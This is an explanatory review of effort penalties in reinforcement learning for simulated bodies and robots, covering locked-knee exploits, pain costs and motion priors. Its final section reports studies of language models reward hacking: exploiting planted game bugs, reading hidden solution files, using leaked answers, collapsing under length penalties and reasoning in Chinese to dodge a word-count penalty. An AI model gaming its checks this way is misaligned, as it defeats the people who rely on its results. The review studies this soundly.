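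p₀r₀ + γ p₀p₁r₁ + γ² p₀p₁p₂r₂ + …

A violation therefore reduces the current reward and every later one, much as exceeding the hardware limits did for Kordos and colleagues' Go2. The simulation continues, so the agent can still learn from what happens next.

Suppose standing still counts as a speed-limit violation of 1 at every step, and k is 0.2, its final value in the experiments. Then p is about 0.82. Even if standing takes no effort, its rewards shrink so quickly that they add up to only about 4.5 points, however long the body stands. A walker that stays within the limits keeps earning nearly 1 point per step, reduced only by its effort and the usual discounting.

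Milosevic and colleagues compared this method with Schumacher and colleagues' adaptive weight on three simulated humans, using three seeds for each. On the hardest body, which has 90 muscles, the two methods matched human walking about equally well, with best results of 62.9 percent for the new method and 64.6 percent for the adaptive weight. The new method reached its best result after 21 million steps and the adaptive weight after 90 million. The new method also trained much more steadily, probably because its reward did not keep changing in response to the agent's performance.

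Two of the researchers, Daniel Haeufle and Georg Martius, had also worked on the adaptive weight, and the team used its original code, so the baseline was probably fair. The timing is less certain because it depends on when each method's average over three seeds peaked. The researchers also call the match score coarse. The evidence for steadier training is stronger than the evidence for a more natural gait.

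The method still uses a brief curriculum that raises k from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps. In a simpler test with only a speed limit, removing this ramp mainly affected early training. A second version of the algorithm sometimes matched human walking better, but its results depended more on the random seed.

### What remains for the designer

Each of these methods removes one hard choice and leaves others.

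| Method | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|
| Fading forces | The type of help, how fast it fades, and the torque weight, which Yu and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.4 depending on the body and speed |
| Growing body | The bodies, the tasks and when to switch between them |
| Adaptive weight | The threshold for good walking, how fast the weight changes, and four other weights tuned against recordings of people |
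| Energy limit | A limit for each speed, a symmetry limit and 12 reward weights |
| Stochastic decision horizons | Limits calibrated for each body, how to measure violations, and k |

Fading forces and a growing body leave the final reward unchanged, so they can only help with a failure of learning. If that reward favors standing still, the body will eventually stand still. The other methods change the objective or the penalty weight, so they can also make walking the best behavior when a badly chosen fixed weight would not.

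Limits are easier to choose than weights because they have physical units. An engineer can work out an energy limit from a battery's capacity, whereas the effect of a weight of 0.01 depends on the rest of the reward. But a limit that suits one task may be wrong for another. Huang and colleagues point out that low steps save energy on a flat floor but do not get a robot up a staircase, and suggest relaxing the limit when the robot expects stairs.

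## When low effort is itself exploited

A policy that has learned to walk with little effort may still walk in a way that would injure a real body. This problem is clearest in simulated people driven by muscles, because the usual measures of muscle effort leave out much of the load on a joint.

### Muscles instead of motors

A motor can turn a joint in either direction, but a muscle can only pull. Bending and straightening the knee therefore require different muscles, some of which also cross the hip or ankle. Su and Gutierrez-Farewik (2023), in *Simulating human walking*, describe how a command becomes movement. The controller sends each muscle an excitation, and the muscle's activation follows after a short delay. The force the muscle produces depends on its activation, length and speed. Multiplying this force by its distance from the joint's centre gives the torque.

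Many combinations of muscle forces produce the same torque. If a knee needs 50 newton-metres to straighten, the vasti, large muscles at the front of the thigh, could pull with 1,250 newtons at a distance of 4 centimetres. They could also pull with 2,000 newtons while the hamstrings pull the other way with 1,000 newtons at 3 centimetres, because 80 − 30 is also 50. A penalty on joint torque is the same in both cases, but a penalty on activation is higher when the hamstrings oppose the vasti. With the maximum muscle forces from *Evaluating cost function criteria in predicting healthy gait* (Veerkamp, Waterval and colleagues, 2021), the sum of squared activations is about 0.08 for the vasti alone and 0.34 with the hamstrings opposing them. Penalizing activation therefore discourages muscles from working against each other, which is one reason to prefer it for simulated people.

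### Resting on locked knees

Ligaments and other soft tissues keep a living knee from bending backward. Simulators usually represent them with a spring that pushes back when the joint nears or passes its limit. In Veerkamp and colleagues' model, the spring engages 5 degrees before the knee is fully straight and adds 2 newton-metres for each further degree. A penalty on muscle activation doesn't include the spring's force, because the spring is not a muscle.

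Schumacher and colleagues found that minimizing muscle activity led their simulated people to exploit the knee's stop, with "massive knee over-extension". Body weight tends to fold a bent knee further, so the vasti have to resist it. If the knee bends slightly backward, the weight instead presses it against the stop, which can carry the load while the vasti relax.

This is reward hacking, but unlike the soft robots' vibration across the floor, it does not depend on faulty physics. The joint stop works correctly, but the reward includes no penalty for the load it bears, which in a person would fall on the ligaments. The point-mass walker of Srinivasan and Ruina could minimize work without this problem because it had no knees to lock.

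### A penalty for pain

To prevent such gaits, Schumacher and colleagues subtracted two costs from the speed reward:

r = r_speed − c_effort − c_pain

The effort cost has three parts:

c_effort = λ Σ a³ + w₁ × average of (u − u_prev)² + w₂ N

Here a is a muscle's activation, u is its current excitation, u_prev is its previous excitation, and N is the number of muscles with an activation above 0.15. λ is the weight that rises while the agent walks well. The other two parts discourage jerky commands and the use of many muscles at once. Schumacher and colleagues also capped every excitation at 0.5.

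The pain cost is

c_pain = w₃ Σ τ_limit + w₄ max(0, F/W − 1.2)

where τ_limit is the torque from a joint's stop, F is the total vertical force on the feet and W is body weight. "Pain" here means mechanical load that could lead to injury, not a sensation. The force term is zero until the ground pushes back with more than 1.2 times body weight, so both terms nearly vanish in a normal walk. For running, the researchers added a penalty for limbs that strike each other.

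The researchers tested the reward by removing parts of it, with ten seeds for each version. The full reward gave the closest match to human walking, and the version without pain costs gave the worst. But that version also had no effort cost, so unchecked effort minimization can't explain its bad gait. Comparing it with a version that lacked only the effort cost suggests that the pain costs help in general. The published comparison doesn't include a version with the effort cost but no pain costs, which would directly test whether the pain costs prevent the exploit. The evidence for the exploit itself is the researchers' description of what they saw.

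Besides adding penalties, designers can limit joint torque and ground force. Under the limits Milosevic and colleagues set, knee over-extension fell to nearly zero in training. Two papers from 2026 still use penalties. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* penalizes both squared activation and leaving the normal range of joint motion. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* penalizes backward bending of either knee in proportion to the square of the angle. It has no matching penalty for bending the knee too far in the normal direction, presumably because that saves no effort.

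### How closely the gaits matched human walking

Schumacher and colleagues used the same reward weights for four simulated bodies, all without arms. They scored each gait by the share of the gait cycle in which its average hip, knee and ankle angles stayed within one standard deviation of human data. This measure is strict because a natural-looking movement can score badly if its angles are slightly shifted. They trained the bodies only on flat ground, but also tested three of them on uneven ground made of ten one-metre tiles that sloped by up to 5 degrees.

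| Body and controller | Match with human data | Average distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
| Planar, 18 muscles, reflex controller | 0.68 | 2.46 m |
| Planar, 18 muscles, learned policy | 0.67 | 10.42 m |
| Three-dimensional, 22 muscles, learned policy | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| Three-dimensional, 90 muscles, learned policy | 0.50 | 10.59 m |
| Three-dimensional, 80 muscles, learned policy | 0.43 | Not tested |

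The reflex controller uses hand-designed feedback rules to link muscle forces and lengths to muscle commands, and an optimizer chooses the strength of each link. It walked about as naturally as the learned policy on flat ground, but on the slopes it usually fell within three metres, while the learned policy crossed roughly the whole course. The 22-muscle body had the most human-like gait but covered only about half the distance of the 90-muscle body, so a natural-looking gait was again a poor predictor of robustness.

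The uneven-ground test provides little evidence about the effect of the effort and pain costs, because the researchers did not repeat the test without those costs. The learned policy also had a much more flexible controller and was trained from randomly varied starting positions, and either difference could explain why it performed better.

The match scores need more caution because the researchers chose the fixed weights w₁ to w₄ by comparing simulated gaits with human data, using the same score they later reported. The training itself used no recordings, and one set of weights had to serve all four bodies, which limits how closely it could fit any one of them. Still, human data helped produce the human-like walking, so it did not emerge from effort and pain alone.

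The scores also come from the most human-like policy saved at any point in training across ten seeds, so a typical policy would score lower. The gap was probably largest for the 80-muscle body, whose results varied most between seeds. That body also swayed from side to side as it walked.

When Milosevic and colleagues reran the method, the best average scores were 75.8 percent for the 18-muscle body, 69.3 for the 22-muscle body and 64.6 for the 90-muscle body. The 90-muscle body scored well above the 50 percent originally published for it, and the 22-muscle body no longer came first. Differences of a few points between bodies probably mean little.

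### Other measures of muscle effort

Reducing effort or energy is the main goal in 73 percent of the papers that use optimization to predict human movement, according to *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations*. Schumacher and colleagues tried replacing their own effort term with metabolic energy and cost of transport, which might have made a pain penalty unnecessary. The movements were less human, although muscle activity was sometimes low. They suspect that minimizing energy gives too little guidance to a learning method that can find so many ways to move.

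The exponent on activation matters a great deal. *Optimality Principles for Model-Based Prediction of Human Gait* (Ackermann and van den Bogert, 2010) compared eight costs on a planar body with 16 muscles, walking at 1.1 metres per second. The costs raised activation to the power of 1, 2, 3 or 10 and weighted the muscles equally or by volume. The table shows how far the knee bent while the leg carried the body. In normal walking it bends about 20 degrees.

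| Exponent | Equal weights | Weighted by muscle volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1° | 1° |
| 2 | 42° | 1° |
| 3 | 33° | 4° |
| 10 | 26° | 20° |

Walking on nearly straight legs is a milder form of the same trick. It kept the activation of the vasti at 0.10 or less, but caused hard impacts that the cost function didn't penalize. Volume weighting encourages this gait because the vasti are large, so using them adds more to the cost. At an exponent of 10, the cost depends almost entirely on the most active muscle, so volume hardly matters.

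Ackermann and van den Bogert concluded that people may walk so as to limit fatigue more than energy use. Their table supports this only in part, since two of the four fatigue-like costs bent the knee by 33 and 42 degrees, far more than people do. *Optimal Control Based Stiffness Identification of an Ankle-Foot Orthosis* also points out that the peak ground forces in their simulations were about twice those of healthy walking. An earlier simulation by Anderson and Pandy minimized energy and walked with naturally bent knees, but Ackermann and van den Bogert rightly note that it started from a human posture in which the knee was already bent, so the optimizer could not choose a straight-legged walk.

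Veerkamp and colleagues tested four costs one at a time on a planar body with 18 muscles and a reflex controller, without fixing its speed. R² measures agreement with data from ten healthy adults, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Cost per metre | Agreement (R²) | Chosen speed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared muscle activation | 0.37 | 0.51 m/s |
| Metabolic energy | 0.49 | 1.36 m/s |
| Head acceleration | 0.51 | 0.92 m/s |
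| Abrupt changes in ground force | 0.56 | 1.13 m/s |

Minimizing activation alone gave the worst agreement and a very slow walk. A separate penalty applied below 0.5 metres per second, and the body settled just above that speed, so it might have walked even slower without the penalty.

They then combined all four costs and added a penalty on the torque from the knee's stop, because the knee was straightening too far. Agreement rose to 0.72. Metabolic energy made up 60 percent of the final cost and the knee penalty only 2.5 percent, but a penalty that keeps the knee off its stop will always end up small. Like Schumacher and colleagues, they chose the weights to fit the same human data they used to judge the result. They warn that the combination may not work as well under new conditions.

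Afschrift and colleagues ran that kind of check on a cost function that other researchers had tuned by hand for walking at 1.3 metres per second. It penalizes metabolic power, muscle activation, joint acceleration and the passive torque from soft tissue at the joints. The simulated person walked realistically at many other speeds, but crouched walking had a lower total cost than walking uphill on every slope they tried, from 6 to 24 percent. The people in McDonald and colleagues' experiment came to prefer the crouch only on slopes steeper than about 12 to 18 percent. Weights that produce realistic walking on level ground can still fail to predict which of two tasks a person would choose.

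The most recent comparison, *Closing the realism gap in physics-based gait simulations* (Gambietz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested metabolic energy and cubed activation on a three-dimensional body with 92 leg muscles. Neither did well as the main objective. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, the error in the joint angles was 22 degrees with metabolic energy and 13 with cubed activation. Combining metabolic energy with a motion prior reduced the error to 5 degrees. The prior is a term learned from recorded movement that favors postures and forces common in people.

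With the prior in place, metabolic energy gave the better match for walking and slow running, and cubed activation for fast running. Cubed activation made the calf muscles push off too weakly in walking. The best measure therefore seems to depend on speed, which may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies that each tested one or two speeds.

The cost function may be only partly responsible for straight knees. *Modeling toes contributes to realistic stance knee mechanics* found that adding toes to a simulated body made the knee behave more realistically. Some unnatural gaits may be sensible ways to move a body that lacks a useful part.

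### Harm that no term covers

Penalizing over-extended knees prevents only over-extension. Gambietz and colleagues found two other gaits that saved energy in ways people seem to avoid, even with a motion prior that favored human-like postures.

When the muscles at the side of the hip, which keep the pelvis level, were weakened to below 30 percent of normal strength, the simulated person walked faster and took narrower steps. People with this weakness do not walk that way. The weak muscles were working at their limit while the leg carried weight, and the cost did not include the pain this could cause a person or the worry about falling.

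The other appeared when they removed the damping from the simulated ground, so that it returned nearly all the energy of each footfall. In two of the solutions, the body bounced at 4.5 metres per second with stiff knees, very short ground contacts and high impact forces. It used 2.86 joules per kilogram per metre, compared with 5.40 on normal ground. No real ground is that springy, which partly explains the odd gait. The researchers don't rule out that a runner could move this way briefly, but they suggest adding pain, discomfort and injury risk to future simulations of fast running.

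An energy cost favors whatever movement uses the least energy in the model. That movement will be natural only if the model also penalizes or rules out whatever would hurt a real body, such as strained ligaments and hard landings. The limits on torque and joint speed that Kordos and colleagues imposed on their Go2 robot do a similar job. A designer has to anticipate each harm, or notice it in a strange gait and add a term for it afterwards.

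Natural movement doesn't always require an effort cost in the first place. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, trained the same 90-muscle body to sprint with a reward for forward speed, reduced only for moving sideways. It had no terms for effort, pain or symmetry. Instead of commanding each muscle directly, the policy chose a threshold length for it, and a simulated stretch reflex set the excitation:

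excitation = 50 × (length − threshold) + 0.1 × stretching speed

The formula counts only lengthening as stretching speed and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Muscles that stretch together therefore contract together, which makes random attempts during training more likely to produce coordinated movement. The body learned a symmetrical, largely human-like sprint that reached 4.7 metres per second, though its knees bent less than a real runner's at higher speeds.

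This is an exception to the pattern of odd gaits from progress rewards, but sprinting is a favorable case. A body that must go as fast as its muscles allow gains little from wasted movement, and without an effort penalty it gains nothing by resting on its joints. There are far more ways to reach a moderate walking speed.

The comparison with other controllers is also less clear than it looks. Under the same reward, two controllers that commanded muscles more directly made the body dive to the ground after a step or two, and the best of the established methods made it lean forward and limp at about 2.6 metres per second. Schumacher and colleagues had used that method to make the same body run at up to 6.49 metres per second, with a reward that rose in proportion to speed and included the pain terms. The reward or the length of training may therefore have contributed as much to the limp as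 the lack of a stretch reflex did.

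## Copying recorded movement instead of penalizing energy

The main alternative to penalizing effort is to reward a simulated body for resembling a recording of a healthy person walking. Such a recording contains no locked knees or stiff-legged bouncing, so the designer doesn't have to foresee each harm and write a penalty for it. The method came to robotics from computer animation.

### Following a recording frame by frame

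Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, had a low opinion of effort penalties, which they thought took a lot of human insight to design and often brought "only modest improvements". Their method instead compares the simulated body, at every step, with the matching frame of a recording. The reward for imitation is

r = 0.65 r_pose + 0.1 r_speed + 0.15 r_ends + 0.1 r_centre

The four parts score the joint angles, the joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the position of the centre of mass. Each part equals exp(−k × squared error), so it is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For the hands and feet, k is 40 and the errors are in metres. One foot 10 centimetres out of place lowers that part to about 0.67 and the whole reward by about 0.05. Designers can add a separate reward for a task such as walking in a commanded direction.

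The policy also receives the phase, a number that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, so it can match its commands to the right frame.

The recording also helps because each training run starts from a randomly chosen frame. If every backflip attempt started from standing, jumping would lower the body's reward until it learned to land. When some runs start in mid-air, it can practise landing before it has learned to jump. Xing and colleagues' walker similarly benefited from a controller's data.

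Frame-by-frame tracking works very well for a single clip. But if the body has to turn more sharply than the recorded person did, it loses reward whenever it departs from the clip. Tracking a large collection of clips also requires a way to choose which one to follow.

### A classifier that judges style

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replaced the frame-by-frame comparison with a classifier, a neural network that learns to tell recorded movement from simulated movement. They called it an adversarial motion prior. The classifier receives the body's joint angles, speeds and hand and foot positions at two consecutive moments and returns a score, D. Training repeats four steps:

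1. Run the policy and store its movements.
2. Adjust the classifier so that D is close to 1 for recorded movements and close to −1 for the policy's.
3. Give the policy a style reward of max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²].
4. Update the policy to earn more of a weighted sum of the style reward and the task reward.

A movement the classifier judges to be recorded (D = 1) gets 1 point, an ambiguous one (D = 0) gets 0.75, and an obvious fake (D = −1) gets 0. As the policy improves, the classifier has to rely on subtler differences. Training the two against each other can become unstable, so Peng and colleagues added a term, which they found crucial, that keeps D from changing steeply around recorded movements.

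The policy no longer needs a phase or a chosen clip, and it can blend movements from several clips. The classifier's input doesn't include torque or power, so any energy savings from copying must be indirect. The recorded animal moves economically, and the robot can too by moving the same way.

### Four and a half seconds of a German shepherd

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this on the A1 in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They used recordings, 4.5 seconds in total, of a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, and adapted its poses to the robot's proportions. They compared three rewards: a task reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, the task reward plus 13 hand-made terms, and the task reward plus the motion prior. The table gives the cost of transport, counting only positive mechanical power.

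| Reward | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Task and hand-made terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Task and motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

With the task reward alone, the simulated robot vibrated its legs too violently for anyone to test the policy on a real A1 robot. The policy trained with the motion prior used 21 to 32 percent less energy per metre than the one trained with hand-designed reward terms. It also worked on the real robot, which switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

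The robot with the motion prior moved about 10 percent more slowly than the one with hand-made terms, but neither robot's cost of transport varied enough with speed to explain the gap between them. However, the hand-made reward barely penalized effort, which weakens the comparison. As the paper lists it, the torque penalty removed 0.001 points for a combined torque of 100 newton-metres, while matching the commanded speed earned up to 1 point. Copying a dog therefore beat a reward with almost no energy penalty, but Escontrela and colleagues did not test it against a reward with a substantial one.

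### Robots for which copying took more energy

Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, argued that a motion prior copies an animal's poses but misses the way its legs give when they hit the ground. They added a reward for this "give". In one direction, it works as follows. A landing foot behaves as if it had a certain mass, which is smaller if the joints can move freely than if they are locked. The impact-mitigation factor is

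ξ = 1 − (mass with free joints) / (mass with locked joints)

and the reward is −log(1 − ξ). If the foot behaves like 2 kilograms with free joints and 8 with locked ones, ξ is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.39. The full version uses matrices to cover all directions. The factor depends only on the robot's pose and how its mass is distributed, so it favors postures that soften a landing.

They tested the idea in simulation on Husky v.2, a four-legged robot with a propeller at each knee, again using 4.5 seconds of dog recordings. Each cell lists the cost of transport at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second.

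| Reward | Flat ground | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|
| Motion prior | 1.63, 1.22, 1.06 | 1.49, 1.24, 1.32 |
| Motion prior and impact mitigation | 1.33, 1.08, 1.03 | 1.38, 0.99, 1.32 |
| Hand-made terms | 1.08, 0.89, 0.83 | 1.37, 0.88, 0.56 |
| Hand-made terms and impact mitigation | 0.96, 0.86, 0.66 | 1.11, 0.72, 0.54 |

Wang and colleagues report that the new reward lowers the cost of transport by up to 32 percent, but the largest drop in their results is about 20 percent and the smallest is close to zero. The 32 percent figure matches the reduction they report in joint torque. They give only one value for each case and no spread between seeds, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

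Husky used less energy in all six conditions when trained with the hand-made terms than with the motion prior, the reverse of the result on the A1. Husky has propellers on its knees, so a dog's movements may suit it badly.

Copying a dog has also turned out badly on the A1, so a poor match between bodies can't be the whole explanation. Schperberg, Menner and Di Cairano (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots*, a report from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), compared imitation with a planner designed to save energy. The planner defines an ellipse on the ground beneath each hip. While all four feet are inside their ellipses, the robot pushes its body forward without stepping. When a foot falls outside, the robot swings it to a new position. The researchers chose the ellipse size, step height and swing time to lower energy use and to keep the legs in poses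 that let them push well.

In simulation, at speeds up to about 0.6 metres per second, the planner's cost of transport was 50.4 percent lower than that of a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Above that speed, the feet left their ellipses almost constantly, and the planner used slightly more energy than the learned policies. The policy that imitated a dog used more energy than the ordinary policy at nearly all speeds. Schperberg and colleagues suggest that imitating animals may work less well for robots with only three joints per leg.

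The ordinary policy's reward had no term for torque or power, so the 50.4 percent does not measure the planner's advantage over a policy trained with an energy cost. The imitation policy also tracked its recordings frame by frame. Escontrela and colleagues instead used a classifier, which leaves the robot freer to depart from the dog's exact movements. That may be why their method saved energy on the same model of robot.

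### Recorded people and passive walkers

Choi and colleagues tested a motion prior on the G1 humanoid while keeping the rest of the reward the same. The prior came from 127 clips of people walking and supplied a tenth of the reward. They combined it with the tilted gravity they had used early in training. The idea of tilting gravity came from passive walkers, unpowered machines that can walk down a gentle slope because gravity replaces the energy they lose at each step. The table compares absolute power during forward walking at matched speeds, averaged over three seeds.

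| Training | Cost of transport | Saving | Runs in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.564 | – | 0.02 percent |
| Tilted gravity and its temporary rewards | 0.543 | 3.8 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Motion prior | 0.498 | 11.7 percent | 16.0 percent |
| Both | 0.459 | 18.7 percent | 4.6 percent |

The motion prior saved about three times as much energy as the tilt, but the robot got stuck in about a sixth of its runs and its average speed error more than doubled. The cost of transport leaves out runs in which the robot hardly moved, so it somewhat overstates the motion prior's efficiency. All four versions included an energy penalty, but it was very weak. Using 150 watts subtracted 0.003 points, while matching the commanded speed earned up to 1.

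The copied gait also distributed work across the leg joints differently from a human gait. In people, the ankles supply 40 to 50 percent of the positive power in the leg joints. The motion prior raised the robot's ankle share only from about 5 percent to 11 percent, and the hips did most of the work. The human figure includes energy that tendons store and return, which the G1's motors have to supply. Moving through similar poses therefore doesn't necessarily mean using energy similarly.

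Lower energy use is also hard to see. On the real G1, the motion prior visibly straightened the knees and made the arm swing more natural. The tilt made little visible difference, even when it saved energy.

In a separate study of forward walking, the tilt worked best when combined with temporary rewards that included a penalty on positive motor work. At 1 metre per second, the full method saved 9.7 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for the temporary rewards alone and 2.1 percent for the tilt without the work penalty. Leaving the tilt on throughout training roughly doubled the cost of transport at 2 metres per second. When the work penalty was used without its companion reward for moving at a reasonable speed, some robots under tilted gravity dragged themselves along on one leg.

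### What people think of the gaits

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) asked 46 university students to compare pairs of ten-second videos of a simulated humanoid with 56 joints and judge which movement looked more natural. In one video, the humanoid had learned from a reward for forward progress alone. In the other, it had first learned to follow 836 clips of recorded movement, and a second network had then learned to guide it using the same progress reward. The students never rated the progress-only movement as more natural, and they rated the two as equal in 4 percent of responses.

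The two versions earned about the same reward on most tasks. On the stairs, the progress-only humanoid earned more because it had learned to roll up them. The students overwhelmingly preferred the recorded movement, but the progress-only version had no energy penalty, so the study doesn't show whether people would also prefer recorded movement to an energy-efficient gait.

*Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues, 2023) came a little closer to that comparison. In the study, 51 people rated the naturalness of three gaits of a simulated humanoid from 1 to 5. The robot imitated movements that an optimization program had computed for its own body, rather than recordings of people. The reward without imitation included a small penalty on squared torque.

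| Reward | Median rating | Cost of transport | Recovered from a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.0 | 0.59 | 25 percent |
| Imitation and other terms | 3.6 | 0.54 | 29 percent |
| No imitation | 2.3 | 0.91 | 58 percent |

The gaits people preferred also used less energy, but the robots using them fell much more often when pushed. The versions ranked in the same order in two further push tests. Some other reward weights also differed between the versions, so imitation may not explain all of the differences.

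### Choosing between a recording and an energy cost

A recording can specify a style that no energy cost would produce. For example, Peng and colleagues used their 2021 method to train a humanoid to walk like a zombie. An energy cost penalizes two gaits equally if they use the same energy, even if one looks much stranger.

Peng and colleagues' 2018 method had to imitate movements drawn by animators for a dragon and a Tyrannosaurus, because neither can be recorded. An energy cost needs only the torques and speeds of the body's joints, which is why Kordos and colleagues could reuse theirs on two larger robots with little change. An energy cost is the easier place to start for a robot that has an unusual body or has to cross ground where no one has recorded an animal.

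Motion priors also bring training problems. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) criticizes adversarial priors for unstable training and for settling on the style of a few clips. It also found, however, that humanoids trained without recordings moved least naturally, though they followed commanded speeds fairly accurately. The classifier in an adversarial prior can rely on flaws in the movement data instead of on style, which *PDM* (2026) tries to limit. *ADP* (2026) has its classifier compare features of the robot's dynamics instead of its poses, partly so that the reward still makes sense after a push.

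Designers can use a motion prior and an energy cost together. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) trained a Go2 with both. Gambietz and colleagues' simulated walker is the best argument for combining them, since it moved much more like a person after they added a motion prior to the energy cost.

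## Whether effort penalties steer agents toward intended behavior in general

Penalizing effort might steer other agents toward what their designers intended, just as an energy cost can turn a robot's flailing into walking without anyone specifying how to walk. Nobody can record a demonstration of every task that people give to AI agents, but most tasks have some measure of effort, such as joules, moves in a game or words of reasoning.

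That would require three things to be true:

- The intended behavior takes less effort than the unintended ways of earning the same reward.
- The measure of effort counts what is really wasteful or harmful.
- The penalty weight is large enough to matter, but not so large that doing nothing earns the most.

The A1's rapid foot-tapping met all three conditions, because it used more energy than walking and a moderate energy penalty removed it. Locked knees did not meet the condition on measurement, because muscle effort doesn't include the load on a joint. Bodies that stood still did not meet the condition on weight, because the penalty was too heavy.

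The condition that intended behavior takes less effort is the hardest to carry over to other tasks. Strange gaits usually add something to walking, such as arm waving, foot tapping, or opposing muscles pulling against each other. These additions all use energy, so an energy cost can remove them without anyone having to list them. But an agent that cheats usually skips work, as when it copies the answer to a puzzle instead of solving it, and a penalty on effort then makes cheating more attractive.

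### When cheating is easier than the task

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in simple games and recorded when language models used them. The models could make moves and read files. In some games a file contained the solution, and in others the game's source code had a bug that the models could find by reading the code. Twelve models exploited a planted bug in an average of about 35 percent of three-game sessions and read a hidden solution in about 13 percent.

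One of the games was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. The rules forbid putting a larger disk on a smaller one, so a stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The planted bug allowed the forbidden moves. A player could then finish in 2n − 1 moves by piling every disk except the largest on the spare peg, moving the largest, and putting the rest back on top of it in order.

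| Disks | Fewest legal moves | Fewest moves with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 |

If exploiting the bug earns the same reward as solving the puzzle as intended, a penalty of 0.001 points per move favors cheating. The advantage grows as the puzzle gets harder, from 0.002 points with three disks to 0.114 with seven.

Roth and colleagues did not train models with such a penalty, but they varied the difficulty of three games. In most cases, the five models they tested cheated more often as the game got harder. Effort may be only part of the reason, because honest play is also less likely to win a harder game.

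They also varied how hard it was to cheat at Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the location of the answer file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys. The models cheated less as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five cheated every time when given the location and never otherwise, so not knowing about the file may have mattered more than the work of opening it.

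An agent may also need to spend the effort of finding a cheat only once. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often took several games to find the answer file, but once they had cheated, they almost always did so again.

Making a cheat more laborious during training can delay it without preventing it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on math problems whose prompts gave away the answer, either directly or as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Longer calculations slowed the model's progress, but every version eventually earned nearly the full reward, presumably because cheating was still easier than solving the problem.

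### Length penalties on reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write, which is a word or piece of a word, takes computing time. Training often rewards only the final answer, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer then earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. A length penalty favors the shorter of two correct responses, just as an energy cost favors the less tiring of two equally fast gaits.

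Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used the reward

r = correct × [1 − α σ((length − mean) / sd)]

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation (sd) describe the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If α is 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.90, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95. A wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, so the model cannot increase its reward by giving up.

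After 100 training steps, a model with 7 billion parameters used about half as many tokens on simple math problems, with similar accuracy. It used 30 percent fewer on harder problems, with a 1 percent loss in accuracy, and 16 percent fewer on competition problems, with slightly higher accuracy. Much of the original reasoning was therefore unnecessary, especially on easy problems, and the penalty removed it without anyone marking which sentences to cut. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports cutting output by over 70 percent while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. It attributes the accuracy losses in previous work to poor optimization, not to the simplicity of the penalty.

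Length penalties can also fail much as a heavy energy cost does. Lee and colleagues trained a small model with a bonus for short correct answers, and in three runs they also applied a length term to wrong answers. The original model solved 88.8 percent of a set of math problems, using about 5,550 tokens per problem. In those three runs, accuracy fell to 62 to 66 percent and answers shrank to 900 to 1,450 tokens. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes a similar "length collapse" as reward hacking.

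In Lee and colleagues' explanation, a model can raise its reward by giving shorter wrong answers, much as a body that cannot yet walk can raise its reward by standing still. Their evidence is thin. They ran the training twice without the term for wrong answers, and one run still collapsed, to 59.6 percent accuracy and about 590 tokens. The other used 59 percent fewer tokens than the original model and lost 4.4 percentage points of accuracy. The formula they print also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what their explanation assumes.

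Researchers have used familiar remedies that adjust the penalty during training. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the penalty weight while accuracy is above a threshold and lowers it when accuracy falls, as Schumacher and colleagues did with muscle effort. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) rewards length at first, then penalizes it once accuracy stabilizes.

The effect of an effort penalty also depends on what it counts. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which MacDermott and colleagues penalized word count, and the models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter probably found very few. The penalty fell without a matching reduction in reasoning, just as an effort penalty falls when a body rests on locked knees.

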